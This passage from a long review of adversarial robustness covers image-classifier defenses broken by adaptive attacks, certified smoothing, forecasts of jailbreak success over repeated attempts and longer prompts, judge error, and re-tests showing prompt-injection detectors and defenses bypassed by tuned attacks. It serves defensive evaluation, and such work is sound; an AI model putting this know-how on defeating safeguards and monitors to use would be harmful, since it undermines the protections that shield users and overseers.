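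Athalye and colleagues replaced the step that obscured the gradient with a smooth approximation, or averaged over the defense's randomness, and then ran an ordinary gradient-based attack. This broke six defenses completely and one partially. Of the six, four were left with 0% accuracy and the other two with 5% and 9%. The two defenses that didn't rely on obscured gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Madry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy, and AutoAttack later lowered that by only about three points.

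Image-classifier defenses kept failing even after researchers began testing them with adaptive attacks. In 2017 almost no one tested a new defense this way, but about a third of papers did by 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defenses they picked from three top conferences, reducing most of them to the accuracy of a baseline model. They contacted the researchers behind each defense, and all accepted that the attacks worked except one group, which never replied.

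The tests often failed because authors reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without asking how their own defense might make it ineffective. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools, but Tramèr and colleagues had to adjust them by hand for each defense. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A paper's use of the word "adaptive" is therefore weak evidence of a thorough test, since the attack may have been carefully designed for the defense or copied from earlier work.

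Together, the two studies examined 22 defenses and broke 20 at least partially. The sample isn't random, because the 2018 defenses were a whole category of papers from one conference and Tramèr's team chose defenses to illustrate different ideas. However, the team fixed its list before knowing the results and reported every one. A reader in 2020 who knew only that a defense had passed peer review and its authors' own tests should still have given it perhaps one chance in ten of surviving an expert attack. The odds were much better for plain adversarial training, but every defense in the two studies that relied on another idea was at least partially broken.

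### Why the record stops short of 100%

If adversarial training works, developers could simply do more of it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, whose classifier holds the current record, measured how far that would go. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted the error to a formula that, for perfect synthetic pictures, reduces to

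L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the size of the network, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. The first two terms shrink as the developer adds parameters and pictures, but E stays constant. Under the formula, accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching roughly human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. Their record classifier took a little over 10²¹, about a billion times fewer.

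Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 test pictures, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack had made their classifier fail. Assuming people would label all the other pictures correctly, average human accuracy is 90.46%, close to the level where the formula flattens out. The team judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid as tests, because the change had made the original object unrecognizable or had produced a convincing picture of something else.

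This is a small study, and its authors did the labeling. The attack also targeted the network, not the people, so 90% doesn't measure how well humans would resist an attack designed for them. Even so, the study corrects the impression left by *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which described the gap between humans and machines as "astonishingly large". Part of the classifier's remaining error comes from invalid pictures in the test, but they don't explain why it trails people. Without them, its score rises to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

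### A margin with a proof

The defenses in the 2018 and 2020 studies came with test results, while a few others come with certificates. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a certificate from any classifier that copes well with random noise. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and returns the label the classifier assigns most often. Cheng and colleagues' random deletion of words applies a similar idea to text.

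A small change to the picture can shift the votes only so far, because the noisy copies of the original and of the altered picture largely overlap. The label therefore can't change as long as the alteration is smaller than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the winning label and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. R is a distance. To compare an attack with it, square the change to each color value, on a scale from 0 to 1, add up the squares and take the square root.

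Suppose σ is 0.5 and the winner gets 90% of the votes against 10%. Then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64. No attack smaller than that can change the label, however clever it is. (The system estimates the vote shares from a sample, so the guarantee carries a small, adjustable chance of error.)

A distance of 0.64 is a small change for a typical picture from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Such a picture has about 150,000 color values, and spreading the change evenly would move each by less than half of one step out of 255. The usual ImageNet contest lets the attacker move every value by four steps, a distance of about 6.1, which is more than nine times as far. Even if the winner had 99.9% of the votes, R would be only 1.55. The developer could raise R by adding more noise instead, but the classifier would then have to recognize objects through it. Cohen and colleagues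 certified the correct label for 49% of ImageNet test pictures against changes smaller than 0.5.

The proof also covers only that way of measuring a change, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes for the common form of smoothing. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" that beats certified defenses without contradicting the theorem, because its changes are larger than the certificate covers but hard for a person to notice.

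Developers can also prove robustness under the CIFAR-10 rules themselves, but with a large loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. One small network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, almost the same as the 32.64% measured under AutoAttack, but it labels only 44.73% of ordinary pictures correctly.

### Does the record apply to language models?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language models are a harder case than image classifiers. The image contest could limit the attacker to 8 steps per color value because the right answer depends on the picture. If someone replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, "dog" is the correct label, so the change isn't an attack. But a language model should never give instructions for a nerve agent, whatever the input, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may type. Ten years of work under a tight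 limit got robust accuracy to 74%, so there is little reason to expect better when the input is unlimited.

Robustness is also harder to measure in language models than in image classifiers. People can generally agree on whether a classifier has mislabeled a horse, but harmfulness has no formal definition, so testers usually ask another language model to judge the answers. A defense whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers. Attackers also can't adjust text in tiny steps, as they can color values, because it comes in discrete words. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find stronger attacks than automated search does. This makes attacks more laborious, which helps the defender, but it also means that a low success rate for automated attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than it would be for images. The original evaluations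 of some language-model defenses have already turned out to be too optimistic.

Defenders of language models have some advantages over defenders of image classifiers. For one, a model can refuse any doubtful question about weapons, while an image classifier has to label every picture. Rando and colleagues consider the view that this might make jailbreaks easier to solve, and answer that people can ask for harmful knowledge in many ways, including as a series of innocent questions. They add that defenses that only had to detect altered images, not label them correctly, were also broken by later attacks. This is a good reply to the claim that refusal makes the problem easy, but it doesn't fully address how little a narrow filter disrupts ordinary use. Adversarial training makes a classifier worse on all kinds of pictures, whereas a filter on a subject such as nerve agents mostly inconveniences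 the few people with legitimate questions about it, so developers can make it much stricter.

Secrecy and monitoring are the defender's other main advantages. In image-classifier research, the attacker has the model's parameters and can search indefinitely without penalty. Someone attacking a hosted model sees only its answers, may not know which classifiers guard it, and can lose their account for trying. The image results suggest that secrecy alone doesn't remove the weakness, since Square Attack succeeds without the parameters. But it typically needs a great many queries per image, so a service that bans users after a few suspicious requests would stop it early.

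Rando and colleagues accept that layered and secret defenses protect users, but warn that they also keep outsiders from testing the system properly. The failures of 2018 and 2020 support that warning, since outside researchers found them because they had the code, and the defenders' own tests had missed them. None of these defensive advantages applies to an open-weight model. Its attacker has everything the image attacker has and can also retrain the model. Retraining would be pointless against an image classifier, because anyone can train one to be wrong.

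Some researchers also point out that newer models are harder to break. Rando and colleagues reply that the improvement is mostly in average cases and that worst-case security has "barely improved". The UK AI Security Institute's tests support their claim if worst-case security means that no attack works, but its experts needed far longer to break the later of two systems.

The base rate should therefore weigh heavily against any claim that a new defense has removed a weakness, and against a low attack success rate that comes only from the developer's own tests. It has much less bearing on a safety margin measured in attacker effort, because the image researchers never set out to measure that. RobustBench lists ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy, extra training data and network design, but not the attacker's time, so its table would not distinguish a defense that an expert broke in an afternoon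 from one that took two months to break.

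## How attack success grows with repeated attempts and longer prompts

RobustBench has no column for the attacker's effort, but people who test language models can easily count the number of attempts. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. Attackers can also change the request slightly before each attempt. Most benchmarks allow only one or a few attempts per request. For an attacker who can make a thousand, the relevant measure is the share of requests that succeed at least once.

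### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose an attack on a particular request succeeds with the same probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails N times in a row is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1%, the attacker has about a 60% chance of succeeding within 90 attempts and about a 98% chance within 400.

Requests differ in how well a model resists them, so the attack success rate for a whole test is an average:

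ASR(N) = 1 − E[(1 − p)^N]

Here E is the average over all the requests in the test, each with its own p. The differences between requests matter a great deal. Suppose p is 1% for half the requests and 0.01% for the other half. The success rate for a single attempt is 0.505%, exactly as it would be if every request had a p of 0.505%, but the two cases soon separate:

| Attempts per request | Every request at 0.505% | Half at 1%, half at 0.01% |
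|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 40% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 55% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 82% |

In the mixed case, the attacker succeeds on nearly all the easy requests within a few hundred attempts, and then progress slows because only the hard ones are left. A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish the two columns.

Real models show the same gap between the average rate of unsafe answers and the number of requests that can fail. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave 5,694 test requests to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. They collected five answers to each request, then 150 in a separate run. The share of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of requests that produced at least one unsafe answer roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 requests that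 looked safe after five answers, 790 failed in the longer run. Gemma 3n E4B, a small model from Google, gave unsafe answers only 0.63% of the time in both runs, yet the number of failing requests rose from 84 to 290. The experiment used no jailbreaks, and the extra failures came from repeating the same requests more times.

### Why the hardest requests set the pace

To forecast success at large N from a small test, a tester needs to know how p varies across requests. A common choice is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), where α and β are constants that the tester estimates. (This α has nothing to do with the mixture weight in Wolf and colleagues' theorem.)

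The Beta distribution makes the average easy to calculate. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only changes β to β + N, so the integral has a known answer:

E[(1 − p)^N] = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the approximation is good for large N. The left side is the failure rate, the share of requests for which all N attempts failed. It falls as a power of N, with an exponent that depends only on α.

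After N attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with a per-attempt success probability p below about 1/N. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with p below a small value x is proportional to x^α, so making ten times as many attempts divides the share that has not succeeded by 10^α. β describes the easier requests and affects only the constant factor.

For example, if α is 0.4 and β is 4, a single attempt succeeds 9% of the time. After 100 attempts per request, 26% of requests have resisted every attempt. That share falls to about 11% after 1,000 attempts and about 4% after 10,000, shrinking by a factor of about 2.5 with each tenfold increase in attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives the same derivation for models that get many tries at a benchmark problem.

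Researchers saw this pattern in jailbreaks before they had this explanation for it. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) tested an attack that sends many randomly altered versions of a request until one works. For text, image and audio inputs, the attack success rate (ASR) after N samples fitted the formula −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), which is nearly the same as a power law for the failure rate once the attack has succeeded on most requests. A curve fitted to 1,000 samples predicted the success rate at larger N with an average error of 4.6%. These predictions extended to 7,200 samples for images and audio, and to at most 10,000 for any input type.

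Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the Beta derivation into a forecasting method. They estimate α from a small test of n attempts per request and then scale up the failure rate they observed:

failure rate at N ≈ failure rate at n × (n/N)^α

Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The evaluation used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with three attacks, two judges, and two target models, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini.

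The obvious alternative, taking each request's observed success rate at face value, was off by 12.04 points because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible. A request that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but only a 37% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. In one case, the true success rate at 1,000 attempts was 92.62%. The obvious method predicted 77.23% and Feng and colleagues' method predicted 89.44%.

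They also found that an attack's rank can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random alteration did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. At 1,000 attempts, random alteration had a success rate of 92.62%, compared with 75.16% for the trained model. A benchmark with one attempt per request would have wrongly ranked the trained model as the greater threat.

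Developers can also use the formula to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to break 95% of the requests. In three cases where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223, the forecasts based on 200 attempts were 466, 382 and 197. Feng and colleagues comment that a small α makes risk grow quickly, but their formula implies the opposite, since a small α means many very hard requests. They also warn that α and β describe one set of requests under one attack and one judge, so an estimate from HarmBench is weak evidence about a different set of requests.

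### Power law or something faster

If the power law held at every N, a defender could extrapolate indefinitely. Two groups argued in 2026 that it doesn't, for different reasons.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, concentrate on the safest requests. Suppose that the chance of a safe answer can come close to s_max but can't exceed it. They show that the failure rate after k attempts then behaves like

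constant × (s_max)^k × k^(−ν)

where ν depends on how many requests lie near that limit. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, s_max is 1, the middle factor disappears and the power law returns. If even the safest request has some fixed chance of an unsafe answer, the middle factor takes over and the failure rate falls exponentially.

Halder and colleagues found both patterns in experiments. With no attack, the safest requests to Llama 3.2 3B had an s_max of essentially 1. Under an attack that optimizes a string of text, s_max fell to about 0.9, which leaves at most about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of withstanding 50 attempts. A stronger model stayed close to the power law under attack. They conclude that a strong enough attack changes the shape of the curve, and that weaker models are more likely to show this change.

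*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) attributes the exponential pattern to the finite size of the test set. Once the attacker has almost certainly broken every request except the hardest, the failure rate depends on that request alone and falls exponentially, because the request's p is fixed. Likewise, in the two-group example above, only the requests with p = 0.01% are left beyond 10,000 attempts, and the failure rate halves about every 6,900 attempts.

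Biroli tested five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 400 requests and, for the longest runs, 10,000 attempts each. To check whether the exponential pattern came from the finite list of requests, he recalculated the curves for random subsets of them. Each subset followed the general curve at first, then turned exponential, and the turn came later for larger subsets, as a finite-list effect predicts. If the exponential pattern were a property of the model, the turn should not depend on the number of requests.

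He also disputes the power law itself. In his long runs, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. At an exponent of 0.1, making ten times as many attempts reduces the number of unbroken requests by about a fifth, while at 2 it reduces the number by 99%. Biroli explains the change by assuming that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests. This gives far fewer requests with extremely small p than a Beta distribution does, so fewer requests hold out after many attempts.

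Biroli fitted the competing curves to the first 100 attempts on two Qwen models and compared their forecasts with the results up to 10,000 attempts. The failure rates his curve predicted were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The typical factor for Feng and colleagues' Beta curve was 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other. With stricter judges, a plain power law was off by a factor of 20 in the worst case.

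The dispute isn't fully settled. Biroli's theory covers attacks that draw each alteration independently, and he says it doesn't describe attacks that refine a prompt step by step, such as those Halder and colleagues used. None of the models he used is close to the frontier. But his theory fits Halder and colleagues' main observation, because a stronger attack raises p for every request, so the attacker reaches the hardest one sooner.

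For defenders, whether a forecast is too high or too low matters more than which curve fits best. If the exponent rises with N, a fixed power law fitted to a small test will underestimate attack success. Feng and colleagues' own forecasts for 1,000 attempts were also mostly too low, with nine of the twelve below the true success rate, two above it and one exact.

On a defended model, success may instead level off. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on three open-weight models. Within 100 draws, it broke 95% to 97% of requests on the undefended models, but only 67%, 22% and 15% when each model had to check the request for harm before answering. If p is zero for some of the remaining requests, success stays below 100% however long the attacker continues. But 100 draws can't establish that p is zero, because with a p of 0.01%, all 100 would still fail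 99% of the time.

Filters can also keep attack success from rising quickly over repeated attempts. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) compared sets of instructions for a language model that screens requests, measuring the share of harmful requests that got past the screen at least once in N tries. With instructions from two standard optimization methods, that share reached 80%, by the 40th try in one case and the 100th in the other. With instructions chosen to meet a strict limit on missed attacks, it was still at or below 7% after 100 tries. The method's certificate covers only single queries, so the result for repeated tries is experimental, not proven. The strict version is a threshold margin and presumably causes more over-refusal.

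### Judges that make mistakes

All of these curves depend on the judge that decides which answers count as harmful. Suppose that the judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability f. After K answers to a request, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)^K

This is the attacker's formula with f in place of p. If f is 1%, meaning that one refusal in 100 is wrongly scored as a jailbreak, a request that the model refuses every time still has a 63% chance of counting as jailbroken after 100 answers. An error rate that barely affects a test with one attempt can therefore account for most of the reported jailbreaks in a test with a thousand.

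Biroli checked his judges against human readers. On the same answers, one judge flagged 4.4% as unsafe and a stricter one flagged 0.3%. The readers agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's, so the first judge wrongly flagged roughly 3.8% of all answers and the second about 0.06%. If these false alarms were spread evenly over requests, the first judge would wrongly mark 98% of requests as broken within 100 answers per request. The second would wrongly mark 6% within 100 answers and nearly 100% within 10,000. False alarms probably cluster on certain requests, so the real figures should be lower. Biroli's conclusions about the shape of the curve held under both judges, but its height depends heavily on which judge is used.

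The same audit found errors in the other direction. The readers considered 3% of the answers that both judges had passed to be harmful, with a margin of error from 1% to 9%. Since the judges pass nearly everything, they could have missed more harmful answers than either one caught, and an attacker reading the output would notice them.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the measured success rate can depend heavily on the choice of judge. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, the success rate was 0% under all three judging methods. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% when judged by a search for refusal phrases, 80% by a trained classifier, and 50% by a larger language model that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

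The 100% figure is inflated because the phrase search counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, although some were incoherent or off topic. Humans did not check even the 50% figure. Still, Nguyen and colleagues take the rise from zero as a sign that safety training makes unsafe answers unlikely but not impossible, which would fit Wolf and colleagues' mixture theory.

Human readers can correct false alarms by checking only the flagged answers to each request, and they can stop at the first genuine success because one is enough for the request to count. Missed successes are harder to correct because readers have to look for them among the answers the judge did not flag.

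### One attempt with a longer prompt

Instead of trying again, an attacker can use a longer prompt. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) studied prompts that contain a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, followed by the real request. Each exchange is called a shot. On Claude 2.0, then a current model, the attack never worked with 5 shots, but with 256 it worked consistently on some of the tasks. On a test of malevolent personality traits, about 128 shots were enough for all five models compared, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B.

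They found a power law here as well, although it measures something else. The curves for repeated attempts describe how many requests have yielded, whereas this one describes how likely the model is to give a harmful answer as the prompt grows:

−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots, C sets the starting point, and α is the slope. If K were above zero, it would limit the attack, because the typical probability could never exceed e^(−K).

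Anil and colleagues tracked the formula's parameters during the two standard kinds of safety training, supervised learning from good examples and reinforcement learning. Both made a harmful answer less likely when the prompt had few shots, but neither reduced α. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 10, α is 0.5 and K is 0. The typical chance of a harmful answer is then about 1 in 22,000 with one shot and 37% with 100 shots. If safety training doubles C, the chance with one shot drops to about 1 in 485 million, but 400 shots bring it back to 37%. If training had halved α instead of doubling C, the attacker would have needed 10,000 shots to reach 37%.

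So the rate on a short test can improve by a factor of more than 20,000 while the attacker's prompt only has to get four times longer. In Wolf and colleagues' mixture argument, the required prompt length similarly grows in proportion to the logarithm of the improvement. In Anil and colleagues' formula it grows somewhat faster, which is slightly better for the defender.

Anil and colleagues also trained models to respond harmlessly to prompts of this kind, but long enough prompts still got through. The attack strengthened faster with prompt length on larger models, probably because they are better at learning from examples in general. The researchers also found power laws on many ordinary tasks, where users want the model to learn from examples in the prompt. If the attack relies on the same mechanism, removing the vulnerability may damage that ability.

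Other defenses worked better than training. Schaeffer, one of the paper's co-authors, reports that modifying the prompt before the model reads it cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. A developer can also cap prompt length, though this makes the model less useful to people with long documents. Limiting the number of attempts does little against this attack, because a single very long prompt may be enough. The experiments used models from 2023, and current models may not have the same slopes, but the finding about training is still a reason to ask developers for results at several prompt lengths.

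### Reading a test with one attempt or a hundred

Developers can still use a test with a single attempt per request to bound the success rate after N independent attempts. If the single-attempt rate is r, the rate after N attempts is at least r and at most 1 − (1 − r)^N, the value it would have if every request were equally hard. These bounds hold for any mix of easy and hard requests, not just one that follows a Beta distribution or a bell curve. The first column of the table above is therefore a ceiling for any set of requests with an average single-attempt success rate of 0.505%.

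The ceiling's usefulness depends on N, the number of attempts. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that one family of fixed attacks succeeded in 80 of roughly 50,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, or 0.17%, and in 17 on Claude Fable 5, or 0.04%. For Opus 4.8, the ceiling is about 3% after 20 attempts and 82% after 1,000. The true figure at 1,000 could be far lower, because if all the successes came from 2% of the requests, the success rate would never rise above 2%. The study counts successes per attempt, not per request, so its percentages don't show whether the successes were concentrated in a few requests or spread evenly across them.

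The same 0.17% is therefore reassuring if account monitoring stops an attacker after about 20 attempts, and close to meaningless if nothing does.

A test with 100 attempts per request narrows the range considerably. Suppose a developer makes 100 attempts on each of 159 requests, the number in Feng and colleagues' test, and all 15,900 fail. The average p is then below about 0.02% with 95% confidence, and the success rate for the same attack on the same requests is at most 2% after 100 attempts, 17% after 1,000 and 85% after 10,000. The evidence about any single request is much weaker, since a p of 3% would produce no successes in 100 attempts about 5% of the time.

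If some attempts succeed, the developer can fit a curve to the results and extrapolate. Forecasts for ten times as many attempts have been accurate to within a few percentage points on the models tested. For a hundred times as many, different curves disagree by a factor of two or more on how many requests the safeguards still block, and no one has checked any of them that far on a frontier model.

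Testers can also choose which requests to retest first. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a simple model on the five-answer results to predict which of the apparently safe requests would fail later. The 10% of requests it ranked riskiest contained 25% of the hidden failures on Qwen and 19% on Gemma. Retesting those requests first finds failures sooner, but testers shouldn't use the resulting sample to estimate the overall failure rate because it is unrepresentative. Attackers could use the same method if they wanted any harmful answer rather than a particular one.

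Publishing the whole curve of success rate against number of calls to the target model would help most. *Fair ASR* (2026) proposes that testers give every attack the same budget of calls and report the success rate at each number of calls up to the limit. This would show when the ranking of two attacks reverses, which a single success rate cannot show. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' comparisons, one attack led another by 32 points but trailed it by 50 after the researchers changed the number of answers each could use and how one of them organized its search.

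Even a complete curve describes only one attack. A different family of attacks, which rewords requests persuasively, succeeded on 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5, about ten times the rate of the fixed attacks. On Opus 4.8 it succeeded on 3.00% of attempts, about eighteen times the rate of the fixed attacks. For 20 attempts on Opus 4.8, switching to this family raises the ceiling on attack success from 3% to 46%.

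## Re-testing published defenses with attacks designed against them

Most of the attacks behind those curves were general-purpose. An attacker can instead study a particular defense and tune the attack to it, as Athalye's and Tramèr's teams did with image classifiers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did this to twelve published defenses for language models. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

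### Twelve defenses

Two of the twelve defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect against jailbreaks. The other ten protect against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent work for the third party instead of its user.

Three of the defenses change the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks the trusted part, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted part, and RPO adds an instruction that its designers optimized against known jailbreaks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks, fixed attacks got past Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time on most models. Adaptive attacks beat RPO 98% of the time.

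Three other defenses train the model on examples of attacks. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers failed on every harmful request in its test, and StruQ failed in every case the team tried.

Four of the defenses are detectors, small classifiers that screen text for attacks. When protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor each failed in at least 90% of the scenarios, and PIGuard failed in 71%.

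The last two defenses depend on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads suspicious text, and flags the text if the model fails. The adaptive attack beat it every time. MELON runs the agent again with a dummy request and flags any action that appears in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95% when the attacker knew its paper and code.

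Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks using gradients, reinforcement learning, a language model that proposes variations on earlier attempts, and a contest for people. The contest had more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the language-model search attempted, at least one contestant succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. This compares the combined results of hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, one did better than the search, with 75%, and two did worse.

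Most individual submissions failed. When Protect AI's detector was defending GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting, the share of submissions that succeeded rounds to 0.0%. A margin based on the average submission's success rate would have looked excellent, yet Nasr and colleagues report that contestants beat every challenge.

### Why fixed tests overstate robustness

Designers usually build a defense by studying known attacks, then test it on attacks of the same kind. Suppose a benchmark contains ten attack templates out of a thousand that exist. A designer trains the model until all ten fail, and the training also blocks 90% of the others. The attack success rate on the benchmark is now 0%, but an attacker who tries the other templates at random will find one that works after about ten tries.

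A fixed test can also fail to show which defenses help. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defense, so its success rate stayed at 0% when Nasr and colleagues added each of seven defenses. Their adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time on the undefended model, 47% with Spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard, 75% with PromptGuard, and 81% with Protect AI's detector. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time, but they didn't test this. Their headline success rate of 90% fits the other three models in that comparison better.

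Later work found the same pattern with smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) re-tested defenses on the small model Qwen3 4B. The highest attack success rate averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well against the fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50% of the time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues had already broken all eight prompt-injection defenses they tested more than half the time. The gap between fixed and adaptive results ranges from about 20 percentage points to more than 90, so no standard correction can convert a fixed-test rate into an adaptive one.

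### How much effort the attacks took

Nasr and colleagues set out to learn whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They wouldn't call a defense secure if a cluster of GPUs could beat it in a day. That standard is sensible for a claim of security, but a novice who could rent the cluster might still not know how to run the attack.

They did count queries for the language-model search, however. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the median covers only the searches that succeeded:

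| Added defense | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
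| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The best of these defenses made the attacker send about three and a half times as many queries. That is a small margin next to the fortyfold rise in expert hours that the UK AI Security Institute measured between two systems. With PIGuard, the agent also completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as without it. Part of PIGuard's robustness may therefore come from blocking too much, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that this robustness would last if someone tuned the filter to an acceptable level of over-refusal.

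Defenders can fairly object that these attackers had advantages a casual attacker lacks. The search had access to the detectors' confidence scores and was never banned for failed attempts, and a standard run of the gradient method takes about 256,000 queries to produce one short string. But the objection is weak against the search, which usually needed only a few dozen queries. A service that banned accounts after 20 suspicious requests would have stopped more than half of the successful searches against PIGuard but fewer than half of those against Spotlighting.

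*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) updates the red-team study in which fixed attacks almost never worked on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. It reports that adaptive attacks, which rewrite their prompts in response to refusals, can succeed with few resources. One of them, a tree search, got harmful answers to 5.0% of 7,826 harmful requests on Fable 5 and 8.5% on Opus 4.8. Adaptive attacks produced 92% of all confirmed jailbreaks on Fable 5 and 76% on Opus 4.8. An open-weight model generated the attacks, and at least four of five judge models had to agree that an answer was harmful. No one has checked the judgments by hand on a large scale.

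Slightly more than half of the tree search's successes on Fable 5 came at the first of its three steps, and far fewer came at the third. Franco concludes that attackers get diminishing returns from extra computing. For about one request in twenty on Fable 5, then, the safety margin was almost zero, measured by the computing an attacker needs. The study doesn't show how much computing it would take to break the other nineteen, because the search stopped after three steps.

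Returns would diminish even if every request eventually broke. In the earlier Beta example with α = 0.4, the first attempt breaks more requests than any single later attempt, but the next 99 together break about seven times as many as the first.

Longer searches have found many successes late:

- Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's figures for adaptive prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred.
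- Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, attacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon with a group of cooperating AI agents. They succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within the full budget of 320, so more scenarios broke in the second half of the search than in the first.
- Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tried to extract passwords from a chatbot under several defenses. None of the defenses had leaked nearly everything after 250 attacks, but five did so later, after between 390 and 2,770. Each time, a long run of near-failures ended in a sudden breakthrough.

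The search Nasr's team ran usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. How attack success changes with more queries depends on both the attacker and the target, and a three-step search is too short to show that the remaining requests are hard to break.

### Whether a bypass gives useful answers

Getting past a safeguard may not get the attacker what he wants. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much worse a model's answers become when it answers under a jailbreak. They define the tax as

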